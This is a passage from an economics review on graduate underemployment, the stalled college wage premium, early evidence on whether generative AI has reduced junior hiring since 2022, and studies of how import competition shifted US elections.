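| 2004–2012 | 2.61 | 1.84 | +0.2 |

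In this calculation, the college wage premium almost stops growing after 2004 because the supply of graduates grew faster, while demand growth did not change. By Autor's own figures, the premium rose 1.65 log points between 2004 and 2012 and would have risen 5.47 if supply had kept growing at its earlier pace. He looked for a break in demand in the early 2000s and found "pretty thin evidence". The years just after 2000 lie slightly below the trend, and the last three years lie slightly above it.

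Autor's dates are a problem for the theory that firms finished installing computers and then needed fewer skilled people. Investment in information technology as a share of the economy collapsed after 1999, which fits the theory, but the slowdown in demand for skill came in about 1992, when this investment was growing very quickly. Autor calls the slowdown a puzzle and notes that no formal model explained it.

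However, Autor's *D* measures demand for graduates relative to other workers, while Beaudry and colleagues are concerned with demand for cognitive work itself. If the price of cognitive work falls by 2% and the price of manual work by 8%, graduates gain relative to manual workers even though both are worse off. Relative demand for graduates could therefore keep growing during a cascade that hurts the people at the bottom the most. The model also gives each kind of worker a separate job, so it cannot represent a graduate who becomes a clerk. Autor's evidence is strong against the claim that employers turned away from graduates in favour of other workers after 2000, but much weaker on whether they wanted less cognitive work.

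### What later work makes of the flat premium

Autor's supply explanation depends heavily on σ. Bengali and colleagues extended the data to 2023, divided workers into 16 groups by age and sex, and allowed σ to change. They estimate it at about 2.5 for 1961 to 1996 and about 6 for 1997 to 2023. At a σ of 6, the extra graduates who arrived between 2004 and 2012 would have lowered the premium by only about 1 log point, compared with about 4 log points at Autor's value. They conclude that demand explains most of the stagnation. In their preferred model, demand growth slows after the mid-1980s, and demand begins to lower the premium around 2010.

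The estimate of 6 is imprecise, with a standard error consistent with values from about 3 to more than 30. The preferred model also implies that by the end of the period extra graduates raised the premium, which makes little economic sense, and Bengali and colleagues do not rely on that result. A change in σ is hard to tell from a change in demand when the overall supply of graduates has only one value a year.

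Job advertisements also point to weaker demand. McKay (2025), in *What happened to the college wage premium?*, reports that in 2010 there were 1.2 online postings that required a degree for each one that didn't, and that this ratio had fallen to 0.6 by 2020. Some of the fall could come from changes in which employers advertise online, or from employers dropping degree requirements for the same jobs. Bengali told McKay that the stagnation predates recent AI tools and that she wouldn't attribute it specifically to them.

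*Recent Flattening in the Higher Education Wage Premium* (Valletta 2018), the chapter Autor was commenting on, separates people with only a bachelor's degree from those with a postgraduate degree. The bachelor's-only premium over high school graduates was 0.270 log points in 1980, 0.451 in 2000 and 0.477 in 2015. The postgraduate premium kept growing after 2000, from 0.648 to 0.727 in 2010, and then slipped to 0.712.

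Valletta compared two explanations for the flattening of the graduate wage premium. One is polarization, in which technology removes mid-level jobs, including some that graduates held, and the other is the skill downgrading that Beaudry and colleagues describe. Shifts in employment and pay between broad occupations explain part of the flattening, mainly for people without postgraduate degrees, which fits polarization. A substantial part happened within broad occupations, which fits downgrading, with graduates and non-graduates competing for similar jobs. He concludes that both contributed. The result within occupations is weaker evidence for downgrading than it may seem, since employers could also have come to value a degree less in jobs that graduates had always done.

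Even on Autor's account, graduates could have moved into less skilled work. Suppose a town has 200 working-age people, 100 of them graduates, and 80 cognitive jobs, 70 of them held by graduates. The other 30 graduates do something else. Some years later the town has 130 graduates and 92 cognitive jobs, 85 of them held by graduates. Demand for cognitive work has grown by 15%, but the number of graduates without cognitive jobs has risen from 30 to 45.

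Downgrading has increased in the town, but there is no obvious cascade. The number of people who need other work, or have none, has fallen from 120 to 108. Many of the extra graduate clerks would have been clerks even without a degree. The remaining non-graduates may still suffer, because employers who rank applicants by education now have more graduates to put ahead of them. If the number of cognitive jobs had instead fallen to 70, 130 people would be competing for the town's other jobs. The finding that more graduates hold clerical jobs is therefore fairly secure whichever side is right about demand. The claim that they pushed other people out of work depends much more on an absolute fall in demand for cognitive work, which is disputed.

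### Technologies that need less skill as they age

The stalled premium may also reflect the age of the technologies people use. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, argue that graduates learn new technologies faster than other workers, and that this advantage fades as a technology becomes standard. The premium then depends on how many new technologies are in use. If new technologies arrive more slowly, the premium stops rising, even when no single technology has become worse for graduates.

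*New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (NBER, 2026) traces 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. The share of jobs associated with a technology that require a degree falls from 57% when the technology is new to 34% after 80 years. Inventors created 25 to 30 new technologies a year before 1970, nearly 250 a year at the peak in the late 1980s, and about 100 a year by the mid-2000s. In the paper's calibrated model, the college premium rises 32% between 1980 and 2010 and begins to fall in the 2010s.

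The peak in new technologies is a plausible explanation for the slowdown that puzzled Autor, because it came a few years earlier. The timing matches only loosely, since the premium in the model doesn't flatten until after 2010. The model better explains where and for whom the premium rose. New technologies reach dense cities first, and the model accounts for 6.2 of the 8.7 log points by which the premium grew faster in urban than in rural areas between 1980 and 2005. It also accounts for half of the extra rise among young workers.

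The job postings cover only 2011 to 2023, so the 80-year decline is inferred largely by comparing old technologies with new ones in recent advertisements. Some older technologies may never have needed many graduates. A companion study by Autor and three co-authors finds a similar pattern in pay. Workers in occupations first listed in the census between 2000 and 2018 earn 4.7 log points more than comparable workers elsewhere, while those in occupations first listed in the 1970s earn slightly less.

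Under this explanation, people without degrees can take over work that used to need a graduate once a technology becomes standard, so the premium may stall because they are moving up. McKay cites a finding by *The Economist* that American professional and business services employ more people without a university education than 15 years earlier, although there are fewer such people in the population. That is hard to reconcile with the view that graduates only push others into lower-skilled jobs. However, Beaudry and colleagues found that high school workers shifted into manual jobs. Both findings could hold for different people, for instance if experienced office staff without degrees kept their jobs while school leavers could no longer get in.

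### How long people stay down

Underemployment that rises during a recession can stay high after the recession ends. The American Economic Association's *Understanding "underemployment"* (2019) summarises measurements published by Barnichon and Zylberberg, which show that the share of US graduates in occupations with lower skill requirements rose from 38.5% in 2008 to 41.5% in 2012. The number of graduates in these jobs rose by three million, almost half as much as unemployment rose over the same period. Around half of that increase must come from growth in the number of graduates, because about 50 million were at work and a rise of three percentage points would add only about 1.5 million people.

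Underemployment lags unemployment by five to eight quarters, so a study of only the first year of a slump could easily miss most of the downgrading.

Over a longer period, these figures give little support to a permanent reversal. In their 2014 draft, Barnichon and Zylberberg describe the underemployment rate as roughly constant over the previous 30 years, with a slight downward trend from the early 1990s. If demand for cognitive skill had fallen permanently after 2000 while the number of graduates kept growing, the rate should have risen. Their measure keeps each occupation's degree requirement fixed, so it would miss jobs that became less demanding without changing their names, but the steady rate is still a serious problem for the claim of a permanent reversal.

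Researchers also disagree about how long people stay underemployed. Barnichon and Zylberberg's estimate of around five years covers graduates of all ages. Equitable Growth's *Underemployment for recent U.S. college graduates*, which summarises work on new graduates, describes underemployment as mostly temporary but adds that the rise in such spells may be a long-term trend. New graduates probably do move up faster than fifty-year-olds who have lost professional jobs.

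The harm from a spell of unemployment or underemployment depends partly on how employers view it. Nunley, Pugh and colleagues (2015), in *Unemployment, Underemployment, and Employment Opportunities*, sent 9,396 made-up résumés to business job openings in seven US cities between January and July 2013, four to each opening. Every applicant had completed a bachelor's degree in May 2010. Half had since worked as a shop or sales assistant, and the other half had held a job in the employer's industry that required a degree. The researchers assigned these histories at random, along with spells of unemployment of up to a year.

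Applicants who were underemployed when they applied got about 30% fewer callbacks than those in suitable jobs. The difference for unemployed applicants was not statistically significant, even after a year without work. Among applicants who had worked in a shop, those who had left and were unemployed got 12% more callbacks than those still working there. This suggests that employers saw the shop job as a sign of low ability, since concern about rusty skills should have hurt unemployed applicants too.

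These results conflict with the Belgian experiment in the previous section, in which employers penalised a year of unemployment more than a year in a lower-level job. Nunley and colleagues point out that all the Belgian applicants were out of work when they applied, and that the two labour markets have different institutions. American employers in 2013 may also have forgiven gaps because they knew the class of 2010 had graduated into a very weak market. The American experiment also tests an extreme case, in which graduates had worked only in a shop since college, for up to three years. A graduate who took a clerical job in an insurance office might face a smaller penalty.

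A summer internship before graduation reduced the callback penalty for underemployment. Underemployed applicants got 31% fewer callbacks than applicants in suitable jobs when neither had done an internship, and 23% fewer when both had. The penalty was 6.7 percentage points in cities with high unemployment and 3.8 in cities with low unemployment, though this difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, underemployed graduates have the most trouble getting back into suitable jobs in the places where the most people have moved into less skilled work.

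Experienced workers also lose a lot when they have to change occupation. Huckfeldt's *Understanding the Scarring Effect of Recessions* finds that people who lose a job and return to the same occupation recover their earnings within four years. Those who switch occupation still earn markedly less ten years later, and recessions make switching more common and more costly. An analyst who spends a few months out of work and then finds another analyst job may therefore lose less in the long run than one who quickly becomes a clerk.

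## Whether AI has started a cascade since 2022

OpenAI released ChatGPT, the chatbot that introduced most office workers to generative AI, on 30 November 2022. Most researchers now compare the labour market before and after that date. If AI has started a cascade since then, three things must have happened:

1. Fewer people have entered the cognitive jobs most exposed to AI.
2. People who would have entered those jobs have taken less skilled ones.
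3. Less-educated workers in the less skilled jobs have lost work or pay because of the newcomers.

There is good evidence that fewer young Americans are entering jobs exposed to AI. The evidence that they have taken less-skilled jobs instead is thinner and partly contradictory, and economists have hardly studied whether this has harmed less-educated workers.

### Entry into exposed jobs

The most detailed figures come from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at a fixed set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into five groups by AI exposure, using the 2023 task scores.

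They found no economy-wide displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in those two groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other three. This shortfall was 15% a year earlier, and experienced workers show no comparable gap.

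The gap comes from hiring. Workers of all ages have left their jobs less often since 2022, and young workers' departure rates fell at least as much in exposed occupations as elsewhere. Employers' announcements give a different impression. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) compiles figures in which employers cited AI as the reason for 116,175 of the 529,914 job cuts announced between January and August 2026. But an announced cut can mean a post left unfilled after someone leaves, and blaming AI may sound better to investors than blaming weak sales.

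Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data from Anthropic on how people use its AI model, Claude, for different tasks. In some occupations users mostly hand the task over, and in others they mostly work through it with the AI. Young people's employment fell by about 10% for each standard deviation increase in handing tasks over, a standard deviation being the typical distance between an occupation and the average. Working through tasks with the AI had no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster employment growth. This pattern is the payroll study's best evidence that AI is involved, because a general slump would not obviously produce it.

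Government records that match employers to employees show a similar pattern. In *You're (not) Hired*, Tucker (2026) used them to find that hires of people aged 22 to 24 fell in the industries and states most exposed to AI. Their employment there was 12% lower ten quarters after ChatGPT's release. However, Tucker describes the fall in hiring as immediate, and few employers could have reorganised their work around a chatbot within a few months, so some of the early decline probably had another cause.

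Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and raise three problems with them.

**Earlier trends.** By mid-2020, young people's employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen about 13 percentage points above its 2018–2019 level, relative to the least exposed occupations. It was back to about the 2018–2019 level by November 2022 and has since fallen about another 17 points. If firms were only correcting for too much hiring, the decline should have stopped near the old level. Firms may have cut too far, but that is less likely when the decline has continued for three and a half years.

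**Education.** Exposed occupations employ more graduates, so anything that hurt graduates would look like an effect of AI. When the economists compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, the estimated decline for the most exposed group shrank from 18 to 9 percentage points and was only weakly significant. In a second sample it shrank from 19 to 6 points, and the smaller estimate could be due to chance. They treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as the ends of a range. The higher figure is better if graduate jobs suffered because AI reproduces what colleges teach, and the lower one is better if something else hit graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic.

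The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap between the most and least exposed young workers of only 2.2 points from 2022 to 2024, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. The two sources are close within professional, information and financial services, at 21 and 23 points, but differ in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows exposed jobs for young people growing much faster than unexposed ones. Some of this difference comes from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey. If the rest is real, some graduates whom banks and software firms no longer hire have found exposed work in hospitals, schools and government, which would be a sideways move rather than a downgrade.

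### Fewer hires or lower pay

If employers cut pay for analysts but keep hiring them, few graduates will move down and few clerks will notice.

In *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026) used the government's annual survey of employers to study knowledge-intensive industries, such as finance, information and professional services. Within each industry, they compared occupations at the 10th and 90th percentiles of exposure to AI. By 2025, the median hourly wage in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones. They detected no change in employment.

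The 4.9% estimate for 2025 is less certain than it looks. The gap had narrowed from 6.7% in 2024, and the estimates depend on weights that Azar and colleagues use to make occupations with different exposure more comparable. Their average estimate for 2023 to 2025 is 4.6%, but it would be about 1.3% without those weights.

Pay fell more for new jobs. Using data from Revelio, which compiles online CVs and job advertisements, Azar and colleagues estimate that by 2026 advertised pay was 8.7% lower and starting pay 10.8% lower across the same range of exposure. Starting pay fell most in junior positions, including for junior workers over 40.

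Brynjolfsson and colleagues report nearly the opposite: fewer young people in exposed jobs, and little difference in base pay.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The payroll study also finds no large fall in total employment in exposed occupations. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of its sample, so a 19% shortfall among them lowers the total by less than 2%. The survey of employers could easily fail to detect a drop that small because it doesn't separate workers by age. Both studies also find slower pay growth among existing staff. In the payroll data, workers of all ages who stayed at the same firm got smaller raises in more exposed jobs.

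The studies really do disagree about new hires. In the payroll data, young people's starting pay has no clear relationship with exposure, and older recruits' pay rose slightly faster in exposed jobs. There are several possible reasons:

- ADP records base salaries. It leaves out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs and are easier to cut than salaries.
- Revelio estimates most starting wages from advertisements, self-reported salaries, visa applications and survey data. Advertised pay, which Revelio doesn't estimate, also fell, but that could partly reflect changes in which jobs firms advertise.
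- Azar and colleagues compare occupations within the same firm and year, in knowledge industries only. The wage fall was largest in the information industry and too small to distinguish from zero in real estate, management and administrative services. The payroll averages cover all industries.

Payroll records measure earnings more directly than job advertisements do, so the evidence for a large fall in starting pay is weaker than the evidence for fewer junior hires. The smaller fall in median pay, measured by a government survey, is easier to reconcile with the payroll results.

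Azar and colleagues also find that the annual rate of moves between employers fell by 2.8 percentage points more for workers highly exposed to AI than for those with low exposure, a drop of more than a quarter from its previous level. Moves into lasting unemployment or out of the workforce did not rise detectably. Experienced analysts therefore seem to be staying in their jobs, which leaves fewer vacancies for graduates even if no firm ends its junior intake.

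The college wage premium also fell, by 0.051 log points between 2022 and 2026. In the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution, Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín link about 28% of that fall, or about 0.014 log points, to AI exposure. They estimate that wages in a fully exposed occupation fell by 0.086 log points relative to wages in one with no exposure, then multiply that by the gap in average exposure between graduates and other workers, which these figures imply is about 0.17. They describe the result as noncausal, and the blog's author, an economist, writes that he does not see AI as driving the change.

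Their supply-and-demand accounting also shows a sustained fall in relative demand for graduates, the first in a series that goes back to 1914. Autor found only slower growth after 2000. Hassan and colleagues' model of ageing technologies would predict some decline in the graduate premium anyway. In the fall Beaudry and colleagues describe, manual workers lost more pay than cognitive workers did. Since 2022, by contrast, graduates' pay has fallen relative to everyone else's, so any cascade has so far hurt graduates' pay more than that of workers lower down.

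### Where the missing entrants went

Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating into Disruption*, come closest to following the people who didn't get in. They scored each college major by averaging the AI exposure of the occupations its graduates usually entered before ChatGPT. If half of a major's graduates became analysts with a score of 0.55 and half became teachers with a score of 0.25, the major would score 0.40. Because the score uses old career patterns, graduates who change their plans in response to AI do not affect it.

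A study compared majors using Census Bureau records of graduates' jobs and earnings. Among new graduates of the most exposed majors, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13%. Part of the fall in earnings came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. Gioino (2026), in *College grads shut out of AI-exposed majors*, reports that these graduates end up in retail and food service.

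This is the best evidence so far that AI exposure is associated with downgrading. But graduates can move to a lower-paying sector without moving down the job ladder, as when a computer science graduate writes software for a supermarket. And if employment fell by 5 points, some graduates ended up without a job. Hill (2026) judges in *A Clearer Picture of AI and the College Job Market* that research on majors strengthens the case for AI's role but leaves the end of the technology hiring boom as a possible cause.

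Data on occupations provide weaker evidence of downgrading. *How Students and Recent Grads Are Responding to the Rise of AI*, by the Economic Innovation Group, a research organisation, identifies the three most common occupations for each degree and measures the share of later graduates who entered them. That share has changed little for computer science graduates, graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI, or graduates overall. If large numbers of programmers had become shop assistants, it should have fallen.

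The two results could both be right. Orr and colleagues look at the first job after college, when a graduate who will later become a programmer may still be working in a café. Three occupations cover only some of the jobs a major leads to, so graduates could lose access to the other jobs without changing the share. Still, the EIG result makes a very large move out of graduates' usual fields hard to believe.

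The underemployment rate for all recent graduates has moved very little. According to the New York Fed, it reached 42.5% in the fourth quarter of 2025, the highest since 2020. Quartz (2026) reports that it was 41.5% in the first quarter of 2026, and it was 42.5% again in the third. *College graduate unemployment eases* shows that unemployment among recent graduates fell from 5.7% to 5.2% over the same three quarters. This combination would fit graduates giving up the search for a better job, but changes of a point or less could also be noise. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that the underemployment rate has risen only slightly in three years, and it remains below its level in the years after the Great Recession.

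A national average can hide a change in a few majors. If underemployment rose by 5 points among the most exposed fifth of graduates and not at all among the rest, the overall rate would rise by one point. Barnichon and Zylberberg also found that underemployment lags unemployment by more than a year, so the figures for 2026 may not yet reflect hiring decisions made in 2025.

The underemployment rate also doesn't measure how far down graduates move, since it counts a graduate who manages an office the same as one who serves coffee. Wildavsky (2026), in *The Misplaced Panic Over “Underemployed” College Graduates*, argues that degrees still pay off despite the headline figures. The New York Fed's split between "good non-college jobs" and "low-wage jobs" would help to settle this, but the Fed stopped updating it in mid-2023, so it is missing for most of the period since 2022.

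Some experienced workers are applying for junior jobs too. In May 2026, workers with more than ten years' experience were the largest group of applicants for entry-level jobs on the job site Indeed, sending 30% of applications, according to Catrinescu's paper. Entry-level advertisements had fallen by 7.5% in a year, while senior ones had risen by 14.7%. Without earlier figures on applicants, it is hard to say whether experienced workers have only recently begun applying for these jobs in such numbers. If they have, new graduates face added competition, and employers who rank applicants would often place the graduates lower.

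Earlier downturns help in judging how unusual all this is. Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, used government records of employment by industry and state. They took the change in employment of people aged 22 to 24 in exposed industries, compared it with the change in other industries, and subtracted the same comparison for people aged 35 to 44. From 2022 to the end of 2025, in log points:

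| | Exposed industries | Other industries | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22–24 | −0.143 | +0.082 | −0.225 |
| Aged 35–44 | +0.023 | +0.070 | −0.047 |

The figure for older workers in other industries follows from the other three figures and the total. Subtracting one difference from the other gives −0.178, a relative fall of about 16% for young workers in exposed industries.

The same calculation gives −0.168 for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and −0.193 for 2008–2009. Young people lost ground in these industries in both slumps, long before generative AI. This time, employment of older workers in exposed industries held up, whereas it fell in both earlier slumps. Employment of young people in other industries also appears to have risen, as it would if young people were moving into them.

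Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the fall to AI. Using a separate household survey, they estimate a relative fall of 0.127, but when they weight every combination of occupation, state and month equally, the estimate shrinks to 0.020 and could easily be zero.

### The workers already in those jobs

No published study appears to have tracked what has happened since 2022 to less-educated workers in the jobs that graduates of AI-exposed majors move into. Without one, nobody can tell whether a cascade is under way, because a cascade harms these workers as well as the graduates.

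Indirect evidence such as payroll headcounts isn't enough to establish whether a cascade has started. For every 100 workers aged 22 to 25 in the ADP sample in November 2022, about 57 were in the two most exposed groups of occupations and 43 in the others. By June 2026 there were about 51 and 47. If the exposed groups had also grown by about 10%, there would have been 110 workers in all, 12 more than there were. The missing 12 might be graduates who are still looking for work, have gone back to university or have jobs at firms outside the sample. Or 12 graduates might have taken less skilled jobs, leaving 12 non-graduates without work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues can't tell these cases apart, because the headcounts would be the same and they measure education only for whole occupations, not for each worker. Their sample also has too few shops, hotels and restaurants, where many of the graduates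 may have gone.

The same arithmetic limits how large a cascade could be so far. The 12 missing people are 12% of an age group that makes up less than a tenth of the workforce. Even if all of them had taken lower-skilled jobs and each had displaced somebody, that would affect under 1.2% of jobs in the sample, or about half that using the lower estimate, which accounts for education. The effect would barely show up in national statistics on restaurant or warehouse workers, though it could still matter a lot in a college town.

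Three other findings bear on less-educated workers:

- In occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, employment grew overall but fell in the most exposed ones, and workers up to age 30 lost ground there as well. This looks like harm spreading downwards. But exposed jobs of this kind include bank tellers, file clerks and receptionists, whose work AI can do directly. A clerk who loses out to software has not lost out to a graduate.
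- Meng and Chen cite a comparison by Ozimek and Goldschlag that finds weaker employment among young adults both with and without degrees. A cascade would produce this, and so would a general fall in hiring.
- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found that graduate unemployment did not spike in the summer of 2026, either compared with earlier summers or relative to older graduates and young people without degrees. The result barely changed when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't looking.

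Fairlie and Wu's comparison with non-graduates is sensible for measuring AI's effect on graduates, but it would hide a cascade. If graduates found work by displacing people without degrees, graduate unemployment would stay level while non-graduate unemployment rose, and graduates would appear to be doing relatively well. Many studies of AI and jobs have the same problem because they compare exposed with unexposed workers and assume the unexposed are unaffected.

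A proper test would track similar people without degrees in shops, restaurants and warehouses, and compare cities whose colleges produce many graduates in majors exposed to AI with cities whose colleges produce few. In a cascade, these workers' employment or pay would fall more in the first group of cities after 2022, and graduates would hold a growing share of those jobs. The share matters because underpaid graduates also eat out less, so a waiter could lose his job even if no graduate was competing for it.

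### Other explanations and how to test them

Several other events could have reduced hiring of young people at about the same time. Some, such as higher interest rates, could start a cascade without AI. Growth in the number of graduates differs because it doesn't require any fall in demand for cognitive work.

**Interest rates.** The US central bank began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release. Brynjolfsson and colleagues controlled for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates, and their estimate for young workers barely changed. The most rate-sensitive occupations, such as construction jobs, also tend to have low AI exposure. But their measure of sensitivity dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how higher rates affected software firms. Meng and Chen could not rule out interest rates as an explanation. However,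 the gap kept widening after rates had levelled off and begun to fall, which is evidence against it.

Technology firms hired heavily in 2020 and 2021 and then cut back. This can't fully explain the payroll results, which hold when technology firms or computer occupations are excluded, but it could explain much of what happened to computer science graduates.

The Economic Policy Institute, in an analysis of hiring from the same *Class of 2026* series, attributes young people's difficulty finding work to a low hiring rate across all industries. People with jobs are keeping them, and those looking for a first job suffer most. The institute points out that the information sector, which many people regard as highly exposed to AI, employs only 2.3% of young graduates. That figure understates exposure because every sector has exposed jobs, such as accounting and customer service. Low hiring probably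 explains much of young people's difficulty in general, but it explains less well why their employment fell in exposed occupations and rose in others.

If the number of graduates had simply outgrown demand, jobs exposed to AI would have more young applicants and lower pay, but the number of young people in them should not have dropped by 11%. Under Autor's estimate of how easily employers swap graduates for other workers, the relative supply of graduates would have to grow by about 2 log points a year to produce the whole fall in the graduate wage premium since 2022. That rate is plausible, but demand for graduates would also have had to stop growing completely.

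Remote work may discourage managers from training beginners, because they rarely see them. Lambert and Schindler found that controlling for remote work greatly weakens the link between AI exposure and employment. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could on payroll data, the link remained. Fairlie and Wu found some sign that graduate unemployment in 2026 was higher in occupations that people can do remotely.

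Each explanation makes at least one prediction that differs from the others, and better data could check it.

| Explanation | Distinctive prediction | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI reduces demand for beginners | Firms that adopt AI cut junior hiring more than similar firms that don't | Payrolls matched to each firm's AI use |
| Interest rates | Heavily indebted firms cut most, with or without AI, and recover as rates fall | Payrolls matched to firms' borrowing |
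| Post-pandemic correction | Firms that expanded most in 2020–2022 cut most | Payrolls for each firm back to 2018 |
| Low hiring everywhere | Junior hiring falls about equally in exposed and unexposed graduate jobs | Hires by occupation, age and education |
| More graduates | Pay falls in exposed jobs while the number of young people in them holds up | Pay and headcount by education within each occupation |
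| Remote work | Junior hiring recovers where staff return to the office | Firms' office policies matched to hires |

Meng and Chen cite an American study that found slower junior hiring inside firms that adopted AI, and a Danish one that found no early-career decline specific to adoption. Firms that adopt AI early also differ from others in ways that affect hiring, so these comparisons may not isolate AI's effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not match ADP's payroll records to firms' AI use because ADP does not tell researchers who its clients are. They instead grouped states by how much people there use Claude. Young people's employment in the jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 19% in the states with the heaviest use and fell least in the states with the lightest use. However, states that use a lot of AI probably also have more of the technology firms that overhired.

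## What import competition and automation did to elections

Graduates and clerks who lose out to AI will change the politics of AI regulation only if they start to vote, donate or campaign differently. Nobody has yet traced an AI cascade to an election, so the best evidence on how voters respond to lost work comes from studies of Chinese and Mexican imports and industrial robots. In the United States, places that faced more import competition elected more Republicans, especially conservative ones. In Western Europe, radical-right parties gained. Most of the effects are modest, and their direction depended partly on who lived in a place and which party seemed responsible for the losses.

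### Two counties and one surge in imports

No statistical agency records how many Chinese chairs compete with a particular county's factories. Economists estimate it with a shift-share design, which weights the national growth of imports in each industry (the shift) by the county's earlier mix of jobs (the share):

exposure = Σ (share of the county's workers in the industry × growth in Chinese imports as a % of the US market for its goods)

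In two hypothetical counties, a tenth of workers have factory jobs. In Chair County, 8% of all workers make furniture and 2% process food. In Soup County, 1% make furniture and 9% process food. Over a decade, imports of Chinese furniture grow by an amount equal to 15% of the US furniture market, and imports of Chinese food grow by an amount equal to 1% of the US food market.

- Chair County: 0.08 × 15 + 0.02 × 1 = 1.22
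- Soup County: 0.01 × 15 + 0.09 × 1 = 0.24

The counties have equally large factory sectors, so the whole gap comes from what the factories make. Researchers usually hold the size of the manufacturing sector constant because factory towns differ from other places in many ways.

A US housing boom could make Chinese competition look less harmful than it was, because Americans furnishing new homes would buy more Chinese furniture and also create jobs in Chair County. Researchers therefore calculate exposure again, using other rich countries' imports from China instead of America's. If Germany and Japan also bought far more Chinese furniture, the likely cause is that Chinese factories got better and cheaper. The researchers then use only the part of Chair County's actual exposure that this second measure, called an instrument, predicts.

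The instrument doesn't remove every problem. If furniture makers in all rich countries automated at the same time, the instrument could pick up the effects of machines as well as imports. Two furniture counties a thousand miles apart also receive the same shock, so they are not fully independent evidence, and the usual margins of error may be too narrow. Finally, the method measures only differences between places. If the loss of factory jobs changed voting by the same amount in every county, perhaps because people everywhere watched the same national campaign, the estimate would be zero.

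### From cable news to House seats

In *Importing Political Polarization*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) applied this design to American politics from 2000 to 2016. China's share of world manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% to 15.1% between 2000 and 2010. US imports from China rose most steeply just after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. The instrument was Chinese imports into eight other countries, including Australia, Germany, Japan and Spain.

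They measured exposure by commuting zone, a cluster of counties that share a labour market. Congressional districts cut across these zones, so they divided the mainland into 3,772 pieces, each within one county and one district, and weighted every district equally. Nearly all districts changed boundaries in 2012, which makes the later results noisier.

The table compares a place at the 75th percentile of exposure with one at the 25th. For the congressional and television results, their exposure differs by 0.49 points, half the gap between Chair County and Soup County. The last column gives 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates.

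| Outcome | Period | Extra change in the more exposed place | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News share of the cable news audience | 2004–2012 | +5 points | 0 to 10 |
| Donations from the most liberal third of donors | 2002–2010 | +35% | 5 to 65 |
| Donations from the middle third | 2002–2010 | +12% | −7 to 30 |
| Donations from the most conservative third | 2002–2010 | +23% | −4 to 49 |
| Turnout of registered voters | 2002–2010 | +2.6 points | 0.7 to 4.4 |
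| Chance that a Republican wins the House seat | 2002–2010 | +12 points | 0 to 23 |
| Chance that a conservative Republican wins it | 2002–2016 | +13 points | −2 to 28 |
| Republican share of the presidential vote | 2000–2016 | +1 point | 0 to 2 |

Several of these ranges start at about zero, so the true effects could be tiny or twice the central estimate. The more persuasive evidence is that many different outcomes moved in compatible directions and the shifts mostly lasted.

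People in exposed places moved from MSNBC and CNN, whose viewers lean Democratic, to Fox News, but did not watch more cable news overall. About four-fifths of the shift had happened by 2008, and it was two to three times larger in non-Hispanic white households than in others.

Autor and colleagues scored campaign donors by the candidates they supported. They found that import competition clearly increased donations from the most liberal donors and probably increased those from the most conservative, with little increase from those in between. By 2016, the gap in liberal donations between more and less exposed districts had grown to about 55%.

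Republicans gained seats despite the large amount of liberal money, even though their estimated share of House votes in exposed places fell slightly. They appear to have gained votes in competitive districts, where a few points decide the winner, and lost them in districts that were safe for one party. None of the vote share estimates is precise. Che, Lu and colleagues (2016) had found that Democrats gained House votes in counties more exposed to trade with China. That seems to conflict less with the Republican seat gains once votes and seats are considered separately, since a party can gain seats without gaining votes overall.

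The import surge was almost over by 2008, but exposure to import competition had no visible effect on which party won House seats until the 2010 midterm election, when many candidates from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, entered Congress. The effect then lasted through 2016. Anger over lost factory jobs may not have been enough to change who sat in Congress without a movement and candidates.

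Most of the candidates who lost out were moderate Democrats. By 2016 their losses in exposed districts equalled about 86% of conservative Republicans' gains there. Autor and colleagues define a moderate as a legislator whose donors would have put them in the more centrist half of their party in 2002.

The effect of exposure depended heavily on the race of local voters. In counties where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic whites, exposure made a conservative Republican more likely to win. In the other counties, the same gap in exposure raised a liberal Democrat's chance of winning by 21.5 percentage points between 2002 and 2016 and lowered a moderate Democrat's by almost exactly as much. Liberal Democrats there mainly replaced other Democrats, while conservative Republicans elsewhere took seats from Democrats. Because 370 of the 432 districts were majority white, Republicans gained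 overall.

The estimate for majority-minority areas is one of the more precise in the paper, but it comes from only 281 of the 3,772 pieces. Autor and colleagues warn that splitting the data this way raises the risk of false positives. They split it because national surveys showed white Americans moving right between 2004 and 2015 while Hispanic and non-white Americans moved slightly left.

The published paper calls its evidence of a realignment "strong though not definitive". The working paper, *Importing Political Polarization* (2016), called it "strong" in a version revised in 2017. That version classified legislators by their votes in Congress instead of by their donors. The published paper repeats the calculation both ways for 2002 to 2010. The more exposed district is 17.5 points more likely to elect a conservative Republican when legislators are classified by votes, and 14.6 points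 more likely when they are classified by donors. The choice of measure therefore doesn't explain the result.

### The radical right in Western Europe

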